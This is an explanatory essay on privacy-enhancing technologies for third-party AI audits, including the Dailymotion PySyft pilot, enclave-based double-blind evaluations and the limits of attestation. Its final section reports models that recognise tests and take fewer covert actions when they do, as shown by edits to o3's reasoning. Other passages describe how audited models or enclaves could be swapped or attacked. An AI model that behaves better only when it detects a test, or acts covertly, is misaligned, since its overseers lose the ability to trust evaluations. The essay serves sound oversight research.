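# Limits of privacy-enhancing technologies for third-party AI audits

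## How PySyft gives auditors remote access, and the case for it

In a third-party audit, a body that neither built nor owns an AI system examines it. The auditor may want to know whether a chatbot gives toxic answers or whether a recommendation algorithm pushes violent videos. To find out, the auditor needs access to the model, its training data or logs of its use, but the company that holds these, the model owner, seldom hands them over. Privacy-enhancing technologies let people compute on data or models while hiding them from some of the parties involved, and since about 2023 their developers have offered them as a way to audit without that handover. Much of this work uses PySyft, open-source software from the US non-profit OpenMined. With PySyft, an auditor sends code to the owner's computers, where it runs on material the auditor never sees, and gets back only an approved answer.

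### Why owners refuse, and what auditors had before

OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) lists companies' concerns about giving outsiders access to their systems: security, trade secrets, users' privacy, legal exposure, competitors, public relations and cost. OpenMined accepted these concerns as legitimate. Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can copy and run the model, and user logs can contain whatever people typed.

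In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues trace the difficulty to two properties of information. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can pass it on or put it to another use, and nothing technical stops them. The bundling problem is that sharing one fact often means sharing others with it. In their example, a barman who checks a customer's age on a driving licence also sees everything else on the card. Similarly, an owner who shares a log so that an auditor can count toxic replies also shares every conversation in it.

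Older arrangements handle this badly. Open release, where the owner publishes the model or data for anyone to download, lets auditors examine it freely. But *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a 2023 OpenMined tutorial, points out that a confidentiality agreement does little to restrain people who already have the file. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, OpenMined's entry in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance tools, describes the drawbacks of giving one auditor a private copy. The auditor may need large computing resources to run it, and the copy can come to differ from the version the public uses.

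On-site access keeps everything in the owner's building, so the auditor has to go there. The US government does this with confidential statistics. At its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a researcher with "special sworn status" enters without any electronics, writes an analysis at a secure computer, and leaves without the results. If the project passes review, a staff member runs the code and sends the researcher the output. This is safe but slow, and it restricts the work to people who can get the clearance and make the trip.

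With a fixed programming interface, or API, researchers don't have to travel. The owner builds a server that answers certain requests, and any approved researcher can send them from anywhere. This works well if many researchers want to ask similar questions. A researcher with a question the owner didn't foresee has to wait for the owner's engineers to extend the interface, and the owner can refuse, saying the extension costs too much.

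### From a fixed menu to the auditor's own code

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out a theory of the API approach. It defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer constructs by technical and often bureaucratic means. The interaction has to prevent harmful use, intended or unintended, and stop the user from getting around that restriction by modifying or reproducing the system. The second condition matters because a person with a downloaded model can retrain it to remove the safeguards. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept on its own servers and let approved users query. OpenAI could set rules for those users, watch for breaches and withdraw access, which it could not do with a model that people had already downloaded.

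Shevlane's chapter is mainly about deploying AI safely, not auditing it, but it describes an early form of the PySyft arrangement. An outside researcher could upload a tool that automatically analyzes the model's internals, and the developer could run it and send back the results. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter piece on the same idea, Shevlane compared this with remote analysis of health records and noted that OpenMined was already building the infrastructure.

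OpenMined describes PySyft as a user-customised version of structured access. With an ordinary API, the owner decides in advance which questions the server can answer, whereas PySyft lets the auditor write a program to answer a question of their own. If the owner approves the program, it becomes a new function of the server. OpenMined says this combines the advantages of the older methods, because the auditor works remotely on downloaded material, can propose almost any question, and learns only what the owner has agreed to release.

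The auditor has to write that program without seeing the real data, so they work with a mock dataset that has the same columns, types and size but invented values. Code that runs on the mock data should also run on the real data.

### One audit step by step: Dailymotion, 2023

The French video platform Dailymotion took part in the first use of an integrated tool of this kind for outside research on social media, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025). The project came out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups. New Zealand and France founded the Call after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook. Members wanted to know whether platforms' algorithms steer people towards extremist material, and negotiations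 over outside access had become complicated. In 2022 the Call's leaders announced that they would work with OpenMined to build the tools. By the end of the project's first phase in November 2023, four outside researchers had sent queries to Dailymotion and LinkedIn.

To begin this type of audit, the company starts a PySyft server on its own infrastructure and loads what it is willing to have audited. Dailymotion loaded 10 million records of video recommendations, according to *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025). The records linked each video's title, tags and identifier to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. The company also added a mock set in the same format.

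The researchers then downloaded the mock dataset and wrote their analysis against it in ordinary Python. They wanted to know whether Dailymotion's algorithms amplify suggestive videos, and they measured suggestiveness with a company score that combines signals of violence and sexual content. They submitted the code with an explanation of how it would answer the question. PySyft ties each request to a named dataset, so the owner knows exactly which records the code will access.

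The owner then reads the code, can test it on the mock data, and may email the auditor with objections or suggestions. At Dailymotion, the data governance team checked every query by hand. Once the owner agrees, the code runs on the real data and the auditor downloads the result. In OpenMined's tutorial, the owner runs the code, looks at the output, and accepts the request by uploading that output to the server, so the owner sees the result before the auditor does.

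Wagh and colleagues report that the properties of the mock data at LinkedIn were sometimes misleading. The mock set was smaller and tidier than the production data, which had long tails and many outliers, so the team had to learn what the real data looked like through repeated requests.

Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. The main algorithm, which carried 77% of traffic, promoted videos across the whole range of suggestiveness scores, while two others handled only videos that scored below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues think this was probably deliberate, for the sake of advertisers or regulators, though the motive can't be established from recommendation records alone. The top 10% of videos received 75% of the main algorithm's recommendations. Its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete concentration,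 was 0.68, compared with 0.31 for LinkedIn's algorithm. The comparison is loose because LinkedIn's records covered only the top-ranked post in each session.

So the method produced findings about a live system from data that no outsider saw. However, the question was narrower than the one the Christchurch Call had started from, and the findings relied on the audited company's own measure of what counts as suggestive. The published account also comes largely from OpenMined, which makes PySyft. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* credits the technical report to Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia, and the later paper by Wagh and colleagues lists all four under OpenMined's name.

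### The technologies behind the name

Dailymotion's audit needed little cryptography, because the data stayed on the company's server and its staff decided what could leave it. Other audits are harder, because the auditor may have test questions that the audited company must not see, or the answer may depend on records from two organisations that distrust each other. Five technologies address such cases, and the first three hide the inputs to a computation.

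A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's operator cannot read it. The hardware can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software the enclave is running, and people can check this before they send their data.

Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into random-looking shares and gives them to different computers, which calculate on the shares. No single computer has enough information to recover the number. In a version with three computers, a value *x* becomes three shares that add up to *x* modulo 2⁶⁴, and the computers reconstruct only the final result.

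Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, and only the holder of the key can read the result. For instance, in a scheme that supports addition, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum: Enc(*a*) · Enc(*b*) = Enc(*a* + *b*).

An answer can reveal the inputs even when they are hidden, as an average over very few people might. Differential privacy adds random noise to an answer so that, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, the probability of any result differs by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The data owner chooses ε, the privacy budget, and every query uses part of it, so a smaller budget means noisier or fewer answers.

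A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A model owner could use one to show that a particular model produced a particular output while keeping the weights secret.

An audit rarely needs all five. LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of feed data in the Christchurch pilot. According to OpenDP, whose software added the noise, LinkedIn required differentially private queries and set a privacy budget for each. OpenMined's UK portfolio entry says differential privacy covered the queries to both LinkedIn and Dailymotion, but Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion chose manual approval instead, although they also mention a differentially private calculation of the Gini figures. Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used an enclave for the first trial in which both sides' material was, at least in principle, secret. They rehearsed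 an evaluation with GPT-2, an old public model.

### The supporters' case

The strongest argument for these tools is that they reduce what an owner has to fear from an audit. OpenMined told the Senate forum that most of the danger comes from the other things a researcher might see while getting an answer, which it called collateral information leakage. It compared audits to bag searches. A guard who empties every bag sees everyone's belongings, whereas a sniffer dog reveals only whether there are drugs inside. If a researcher can obtain one answer and nothing else, the owner no longer has to judge whether the researcher is trustworthy, only whether the question deserves an answer and whether the code is a sound way of asking it. Those questions are much easier to argue about in public, and removing the need for trust opens auditing to people whom no company would allow on site.

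The tools could also make possible audits that a visit to a company's headquarters could not, because audits of a system's effects on people's lives will often need data that the system's owner does not have. Suppose someone wants to know whether an AI system is connected with mental illness among its users. The platform has the usage records, health bodies have the medical records, and neither can release its data. OpenMined's Senate statement describes a researcher in New York who runs one computation across both collections without seeing or moving either. An enclave could be the neutral intermediary, and each data holder could veto any use of its own records. OpenMined presented this as possible in theory. The Christchurch pilot did not attempt it, since each platform's records stayed separate.

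Beers and Toner write that Dailymotion and the researchers could do without extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the company's data. OpenMined adds that the researchers avoided the legal liability of handling sensitive records. Auditors also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If a model's owner can see the questions, it can train its next model on them, and a private auditing firm whose questions leak loses part of its business.

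Beers and Toner, both at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that privacy, security and intellectual property were good reasons to refuse outsiders access, but that owners can no longer treat them as conclusive now that the technology has matured. They want policymakers to create a legal safe harbour for researchers, meaning protection from lawsuits and account suspensions for probing a system. They also want legal backing for projects that an owner would rather decline, since in every deployment up to then the owner could approve or deny each question. They point to a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

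This is persuasive for the kind of audit that Dailymotion hosted, which asked a statistical question about a log, but the claim that the technology is mature needs more care. OpenMined's UK portfolio entry states that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight, but it also lists as a limitation that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Beers and Toner expect that the largest models will need significant engineering work before they can be evaluated this way. Even a perfect tool would leave some of the worries on OpenMined's own list unresolved. For example, a company that fears bad publicity would still fear the audit's findings, even if little else were disclosed. That is a good reason to take the legal half of Beers and Toner's argument at least as seriously as the technical half.

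Official interest has grown since they wrote. On 27 March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had signed a research agreement with OpenMined. The two will use PySyft and its successors to study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the test must stay confidential. The results will feed into voluntary standards, so the agreement does not require any company to open anything. Five months later, Google DeepMind ran an enclave test on a commercial model, a Gemini Flash Lite, with OpenMined and other partners (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

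### Two other starting points

Some researchers judge an audit by how much access the auditor has. They, and readers of Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager's studies of what access researchers need, see little use in a safe channel if the auditor cannot explore freely or the owner can veto awkward questions. Others first want proof that the answer is true. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) complains that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the system tested is the one the public uses, or that the test transcript is complete. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to work on that kind of evidence (FAR.AI, *AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). Most people in both camps favour privacy tools but disagree with PySyft's supporters about how much the tools can do. Tang wants enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs used in testing every major release, and Shevlane, who asked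 for deeper access for researchers, recommended OpenMined's approach as one way to provide it.

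## Whether the auditor can believe the answer

An auditor who uses PySyft still has to trust the owner, even though the owner doesn't have to trust the auditor. When the owner runs the code and uploads the result, as in OpenMined's tutorial, the auditor has no proof that the code produced that result. OpenMined acknowledges that the auditor also has to trust that the audited material is genuine and that nobody has swapped or tampered with it.

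The tutorial calls this arrangement Setup 1, the simplest and cheapest of five. It works for fixed datasets such as a training set or a user log. The range of questions an auditor can ask widens up to Setup 3, and Setups 3 to 5 add layers of verification. OpenMined says a company would find it very difficult to fake an audit under Setup 5. The tutorial shows how to build only Setup 1. It leaves for later how auditors can know that a result is real and how consumers can know that they are using the audited model.

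A dishonest owner could load a different model from the one its customers use, perhaps one with stricter safety training. It could also leave awkward records out of the log or change the result before uploading it. Companies have already been selective about which models outsiders judge. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a laboratory that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and then published the top scorer. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of research news, identifies the laboratory as Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4.

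Even an honest owner can give auditors incomplete data by mistake. In September 2021 Facebook apologised to academics who had been using a large dataset it had given them to study how people share and read links. Facebook had told them that the data covered all its American users, but the dataset left out about half of them, those whose political leanings Facebook could not detect. The omission was serious because many of the academics were using the data to study politics and misinformation. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the discrepancy when he compared the dataset with a report that Facebook had published the month before. Facebook blamed a technical error. Facebook had used differential privacy to protect the people in the dataset, but this had no bearing on whether the dataset was complete.

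### How an enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave addresses part of this problem by taking the computation out of the owner's control. Besides privacy, it offers what Trask and colleagues call veracity, meaning that the computer's operator can't run a different program and pass off its output as the real result. An auditor needs veracity most, and the enclave provides it through attestation.

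Attestation relies on secret numbers that the chip maker burns into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When the enclave starts, it measures its software by calculating a hash, a short string that works as a fingerprint because changing even one character of a program gives a completely different string. The firmware measures the operating system before handing over control, the operating system measures what loads next, and so on up to the application. The chip signs a report of all the measurements. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, so that the auditor can open an encrypted connection to that enclave and not to another machine that holds a valid report.

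An auditor can learn from a hash alone only that some fixed program is running. To identify the program, the auditor needs a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file, bit for bit. The auditor can then compile the software, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the report, or leave this to somebody they trust. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

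Before sending any test questions, the auditor confirms that the report's signature traces back to the chip maker and that the report contains a random number the auditor has just supplied, which rules out an old report. The auditor then compares every measurement with its expected value. If any check fails, the auditor does not send the questions.

Even when all of this works, the auditor still has to trust Intel or AMD, because the lowest layer of software, inside the processor, is closed. Trask and colleagues think this is tolerable because the layer is the same for every customer, so it would be hard to use it to cheat one particular auditor. The software that the auditor approves also has to be safe. If it allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in and change the program after the chip has signed the report.

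### The trials of 2024 and 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute that used no secret material. They tested GPT-2 with five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. Each side wrote and reviewed code against mock versions of the other's material, checked the enclave and signed its approval. Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation. The process took 28 minutes on a joint call, including 71 seconds to transfer the files, run the test and return the result.

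The trial showed that two organisations could follow the steps and agree on a computation, but not whether either would trust the enclave with something valuable. The institute's side could also see the model's full architecture, which would be unacceptable for a commercial model. OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 work missed its central goal, because neither side's real assets were in the enclave.

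In 2026, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its small, cheap models, for an audit by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as a non-profit think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, provided prompts from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety test, which no model had processed before. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

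Google's model weights and AVERI's encrypted prompts went into an enclave with an Intel processor and a single H100 on Google's cloud. AVERI decrypted the model's replies, and its staff graded them. This is an important improvement on the tutorial, where the model's owner sees the result first and could change it. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

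The partners published no safety score for Gemini. MINT reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential account of its findings, mostly qualitative with some small-scale figures. So the public learned only that the method had run. The evidence that it ran properly comes from the participants, and half of the 30 people who wrote *Double Blind Evals* list Google as an affiliation. The lead author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined. AVERI has tried to stay somewhat independent. Brundage, who heads it, said that it took no payment for the work, and its policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

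### When the model owner also owns the cloud

Trask and colleagues report three ways the 2026 evaluation fell short of their design. First, rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's proprietary code remained, and AVERI could not inspect all of it. Second, Google publishes the source code and expected measurements for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot compile an identical copy because each build uses private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

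These gaps matter more because AVERI was using Google's cloud to examine Google's own model, so the provider had an interest in the answer. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider can break an enclave's guarantees only by colluding with the chip maker, and that the two usually have little reason to do so. That assumption is more sensible for, say, a bank that rents computers from Google, because Google would gain almost nothing from falsifying the bank's calculations and could lose a lot of business if anyone found out.

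The chip makers' signatures would still make cheating harder if the auditor checked them directly. Intel has no obvious stake in Gemini's safety record, and Google could not forge Intel's signature. Under the design, each participant should verify the report independently, so that nobody has to accept another participant's verdict. In the pilot, however, AVERI relied on Google's services for part of the evidence, and Google would not have needed Intel's help to falsify that part. AVERI was therefore relying on Google's reputation as well as on the hardware. The published accounts give no sign that Google falsified any evidence, and its cloud business gives it a strong reason not to.

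Isaac and colleagues at Google DeepMind nevertheless write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." This is too strong, because it depends on the code that AVERI could not inspect having done what Google said it did. Trusting the replies requires the same assumption, since that code could in principle also change how the model answers.

AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup. The joint paper doesn't explain why, but the decision seems reasonable for a first trial of a small model with no published score, where Google had little to gain by cheating. The stakes will be higher when audits carry legal weight. MINT notes that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits from 2028. If a bad result could delay a product or lead to a penalty, an auditor should not accept an attestation that the audited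 company has verified.

One remedy is to run the audit on a cloud that neither party owns, as Anthropic and the UK institute did in their 2024 trial. But that trial used a model anyone could download. Owners generally want to keep valuable weights on their own infrastructure, and Google would presumably be reluctant to send Gemini to a competitor's data centre. Using an outside cloud would be easier for developers that already rent their computers. Google could also keep the machines and let an independent body verify the chip's report, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest without moving the weights. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say that anyone the parties trust can run the verification service.

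### Attacks and failures

Even independent verification assumes that the chip keeps its data and keys secret. In the autumn of 2025, several academic teams published attacks that defeat the memory protection of Intel's and AMD's enclaves, using physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment. These attacks cast doubt on Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud provider who physically inspected an enclave's memory could not recover the data. Some of them also extracted attestation keys, which would let an attacker produce a convincing report for an enclave that wasn't protecting anything. One of these, TEE.fail, worked against the Intel technology that the Gemini evaluation later used, and could undermine NVIDIA's protections as well.

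Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks. That is a fair answer for most customers, since strangers cannot walk into a large data centre. But if the audited company owns the data centre, the guards and locks don't keep out the party whose honesty is in question. A signed report can't rule out tampering if the signing key may have leaked, though the auditor could ask for independent inspection of the machines or insist on a neutral host.

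The failures of November 2026 had more ordinary causes. They happened at companies that sell private inference, where a customer sends prompts to a model inside an enclave so that the provider cannot read them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at one of these companies, Phala, where the server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The attackers also got in through a system outside the enclave. The enclave should have stopped them if used properly, but Phala was not using it on that server. An outside developer had reported similar problems before.

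At NEAR AI, the enclave worked, but the software inside it had a flaw, and an attacker ran malicious code there between 6 and 8 November. The attestation could still be accurate in such a case, because the machine was running the published program and the flaw was in that program. At a third company, Venice, a researcher found a weakness in the encryption that would let an insider read the model's answers.

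Reviewers had looked at much of this code. The company teemoon had published reviews of every NEAR AI release since July and had warned about the exposed part of the system as early as August, but it missed the two steps the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews of Venice since March, including one by Miller, missed the flaw there. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025, and of no private-inference provider whose bug bounty covers that software.

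This is discouraging for AI audits, because an auditor who relies on attestation also relies on someone having reviewed the code well. The reviewers of NEAR AI and Venice could read the source code, whereas AVERI had to approve a system in which part of the code was hidden. However, an attacker has fewer chances against an evaluation enclave, which runs briefly and serves two known parties, than against a private-inference service, which is open to the public all day. Miller describes public logs that record every attestation and code change, so that people can check later what ran on a given day. If an audit kept such a log, a reviewer who found a flaw months later would know which results to doubt.

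### Is it the same model, and is the data complete?

Even if the hardware is sound and the code has no vulnerabilities, attestation proves only which program ran, not that it ran on the right inputs. In the Gemini evaluation, the software loaded the weights into the enclave at startup, and *Double Blind Evals* describes no check that they were the weights behind the public service. Without such a check, a swapped model could pass every test of the enclave's integrity.

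A published fingerprint of the weights would help. When a company releases a model, it could publish a hash of the weights, which identifies them without revealing them. The approved code in the enclave would calculate the hash of whatever the owner had loaded and return it with the audit result. The company would also have to run its public service in enclaves that report the same hash. The auditor could then check that

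H(audited weights) = H(released weights) = H(weights in public use).

Without the last term, the auditor knows only that the company submitted the model it said it would release. The last term is also the hardest to meet, because the company has to change how it serves its customers. But this is becoming more realistic. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published white papers on it.

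Even if the hashes match, the chatbot customers use could behave differently from the model that was audited. Its behaviour also depends on hidden instructions, filters that block certain requests, and any system that passes some questions to another model, none of which are in the weights. Companies also often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash completely even if the answers hardly change. A useful fingerprint would therefore have to cover the whole configuration that customers use, and the company would need to publish a new one with every update.

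An easier check is to compare behaviour. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists model fingerprinting, alongside attestation, among the methods that could support claims about AI systems. An auditor could put the same questions to the model in the enclave and to the public service, and look for differences that chance would not explain. This needs less cooperation from the owner, but it gives a probability rather than proof. The auditor would also have to use questions they are willing to reveal, since the company can see anything sent to the public service. The workshop's organisers warn that weak verification methods could help developers evade oversight, and a company that recognised the comparison questions could use the audited model to answer only those.

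Attestation can't fix a bad test. If AVERI's prompts missed an important kind of harm, the results from the enclave would still have been authentic, but they wouldn't have measured that harm. Keeping the prompts secret does stop them from leaking into a model's training data. According to Trask and colleagues, a 2024 study by Ruijie Xu and others found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. A double-blind score should therefore be a more reliable measure of whatever the test covers.

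Incomplete logs are the hardest problem, because there is often nothing to compare them with. If Facebook had put its dataset in an enclave in 2021, the attestation would have been valid even with half the American users missing. A company could publish a hash of each day's log as it writes it, which would stop it from quietly deleting records before an audit but would not reveal records it had never written. Auditors could also use the service under ordinary accounts and check whether their activity appears in the log, although a small number of accounts would reveal only large gaps. Giglietto found Facebook's error by comparing the dataset with a second set of figures. An auditor who can send only approved questions to a single dataset should include some whose answers are already known from another source.

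## Whether the auditor can ask the right questions

Some audits begin with a definite question, such as how often an algorithm recommends violent videos. Others begin with a vague suspicion, and the auditor looks through the records until a pattern appears. This exploratory analysis is hard with PySyft because the auditor has to turn each question into a program before seeing any of the data. The data's owner then reads the program and can refuse to run it.

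### Exploring data the auditor can't see

Mock data helps an auditor write code that runs, but it contains only what its maker put there. If people have begun asking a chatbot how to hide an eating disorder from their families, mock chat logs won't include such conversations unless their maker already knew about the problem.

Researchers have worked this way for years in OpenSAFELY, a system run by the Bennett Institute at Oxford for analysing the medical records of more than 99% of England's population. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenSAFELY* that researchers develop their code on dummy data, the project's name for mock data, and never see a patient's record. An analyst at NHSX, a former digital unit of the English health service, had some first outputs within a day, but the dummy values came from distributions that the user had set. OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native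 ehrQL dummy data* also explains that some dummy records contain random medical codes in the right format, so a program that selects patients by diagnosis won't find the patients it should.

To learn anything unexpected, the auditor has to send a request to run code on the real data, and each surprise leads to another request. Suppose an auditor needs 20 successive looks at a company's chat logs, each depending on the one before. If the company takes two working days to review each request, the reviews alone take 40 working days, while someone with direct access might finish in an afternoon.

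Auditors rarely get that long. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. If each review took two days, there would be time for ten reviews in 20 business days and two in a week.

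Two days is realistic. According to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023), the service's reviewers, who check tables of results, answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven. Most of the delay was waiting, since about 95% of the reviews in a timed sample took less than half an hour of work. A company that assigned someone to an audit full-time could probably answer several requests a day, though reading unfamiliar code may take longer than checking a table.

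OpenSAFELY also needs fewer reviews. Researchers can look at summary results inside the secure environment, and two trained checkers examine files only when a researcher wants to take them out. Across 84 projects, the median number of requests to take files out was two, although many projects were still running. An AI company could do the same by letting auditors look at summary tables on its system and reviewing only what they want to take out. The company would have to trust them not to pass on what they had seen, which gives up some of PySyft's appeal to owners. For a vetted auditor this seems a good trade, because it removes most of the 40 days.

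### How questions use up a privacy budget

If the owner protects its users with differential privacy, exploration has a second cost. Suppose the owner sets a total budget of ε = 1 and the auditor wants 20 counts of users, with an equal share of the budget for each. Each count then has a budget of 1/20 = 0.05. The usual method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, whose scale is the most that one person can change the answer, divided by the budget. One person can change a count of users by at most 1, so the scale is

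1 / 0.05 = 20.

The average error is therefore 20 users in either direction, and about one count in 20 will be wrong by more than 60. This hardly matters if the true count is 50,000, but the noise would hide 15 users whom the chatbot had encouraged to harm themselves. If the auditor had used the whole budget on that one question, the noise would have had a scale of 1, but they would have needed to know in advance which question to ask.

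The auditor doesn't have to split the budget 20 ways if the counts cover separate groups, such as users in 20 different countries, because each person then affects only one count. But exploratory questions usually cover the same people repeatedly. The owner could set a larger budget, which would weaken its users' privacy, or skip differential privacy and check the results by hand.

### A search through hidden training data

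EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to test PySyft on a language model's training data. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, and an outside evaluator searched them for three fairly harmless biological agents as stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. The search gave a high score to documents that used a term often when the term was rare in the rest of the collection. It flagged roughly 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected them and released only a summary.

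| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

This was enough to answer the evaluator's question of whether the training data contained such material. Improving the search was harder. Many of the documents it had missed were about products and reagents, but someone had to read them to find that out. The evaluator could not read them, so EleutherAI suggests that an owner might release small samples in such cases.

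The table depended on knowing which documents were relevant. The UK AI Safety Institute had supplied a set of texts rich in information about the three agents, so the partners could work out what the search had missed. An auditor in a real audit would have no such set, and if a search flagged 60 documents, they would not know whether it had missed ten or 10,000. EleutherAI sensibly concluded that evaluators should measure how well their method works before they run it remotely, but a search that does well on the evaluator's own documents may do worse on the owner's.

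### What researchers need from a model

The most detailed study of what outside researchers need, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), is about models more than logs. It examines what access was used in 66 AI safety papers and draws on interviews with 12 researchers. It distinguishes five kinds of access: sampling from a model (sending prompts and collecting replies), fine-tuning it (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background material, such as its training data or related models of different sizes.

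Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access strongly influenced which projects they pursued. Eight complained that companies provided too little information about their models, which made results hard to interpret. In one published case, a writer attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training from human feedback, and later learned that the model had never had that training.

Sampling was enough for many evaluations in 2023, though researchers expected to need more access as models became more capable. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, needed the most access. None of the 25 interpretability papers had studied a model solely through an API. The interviewees agreed that interpretability was too immature to use in safety tests but could become very useful for them.

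Bucknall and Trager did not assess PySyft. They collected their papers in April 2023, before the Dailymotion audit, and mention OpenMined's mock-data proposal in a single sentence, as one technical approach worth exploring. Their study therefore shows what auditors might want, but not whether PySyft can provide it.

One detail in Bucknall and Trager's taxonomy does favour the method. Interpretability researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes an input). Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activations. A researcher can also switch off part of a model and watch how its behaviour changes, without knowing the original values. A program could do either on the owner's computers and send back only the result.

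The interviewees disagreed about how much this would keep secret. One thought researchers understood some internal structures well enough to study them without seeing the numbers. Another thought such a system would still reveal a lot about the model's architecture, including the number and size of its layers. That worry is reasonable, because whoever writes a probe has to choose which layer to attach it to.

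### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send prompts may find failures but can't rule them out, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients, which measure how small changes would affect the model's output, to search for inputs that make the model misbehave. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which can bring back harmful abilities that safety training has suppressed.

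Their example of a probe concerns sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor could ask hundreds of questions as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the replies, but might miss the prompts that reveal a difference. If a classifier could not predict the user's politics from the model's internals, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model does not pander to either group.

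By 2026 auditors had a more urgent reason to look inside models, because some recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, is about this problem. In an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing its remarks about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases with its Mythos Preview model, which voiced such awareness in only 0.8%.

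Apollo tests models for AI companies, so it has an interest in getting more access, but these results are a serious problem for any audit that relies only on a model's replies. Apollo asks for access to a model's raw chain of thought (its written reasoning) and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do so too.

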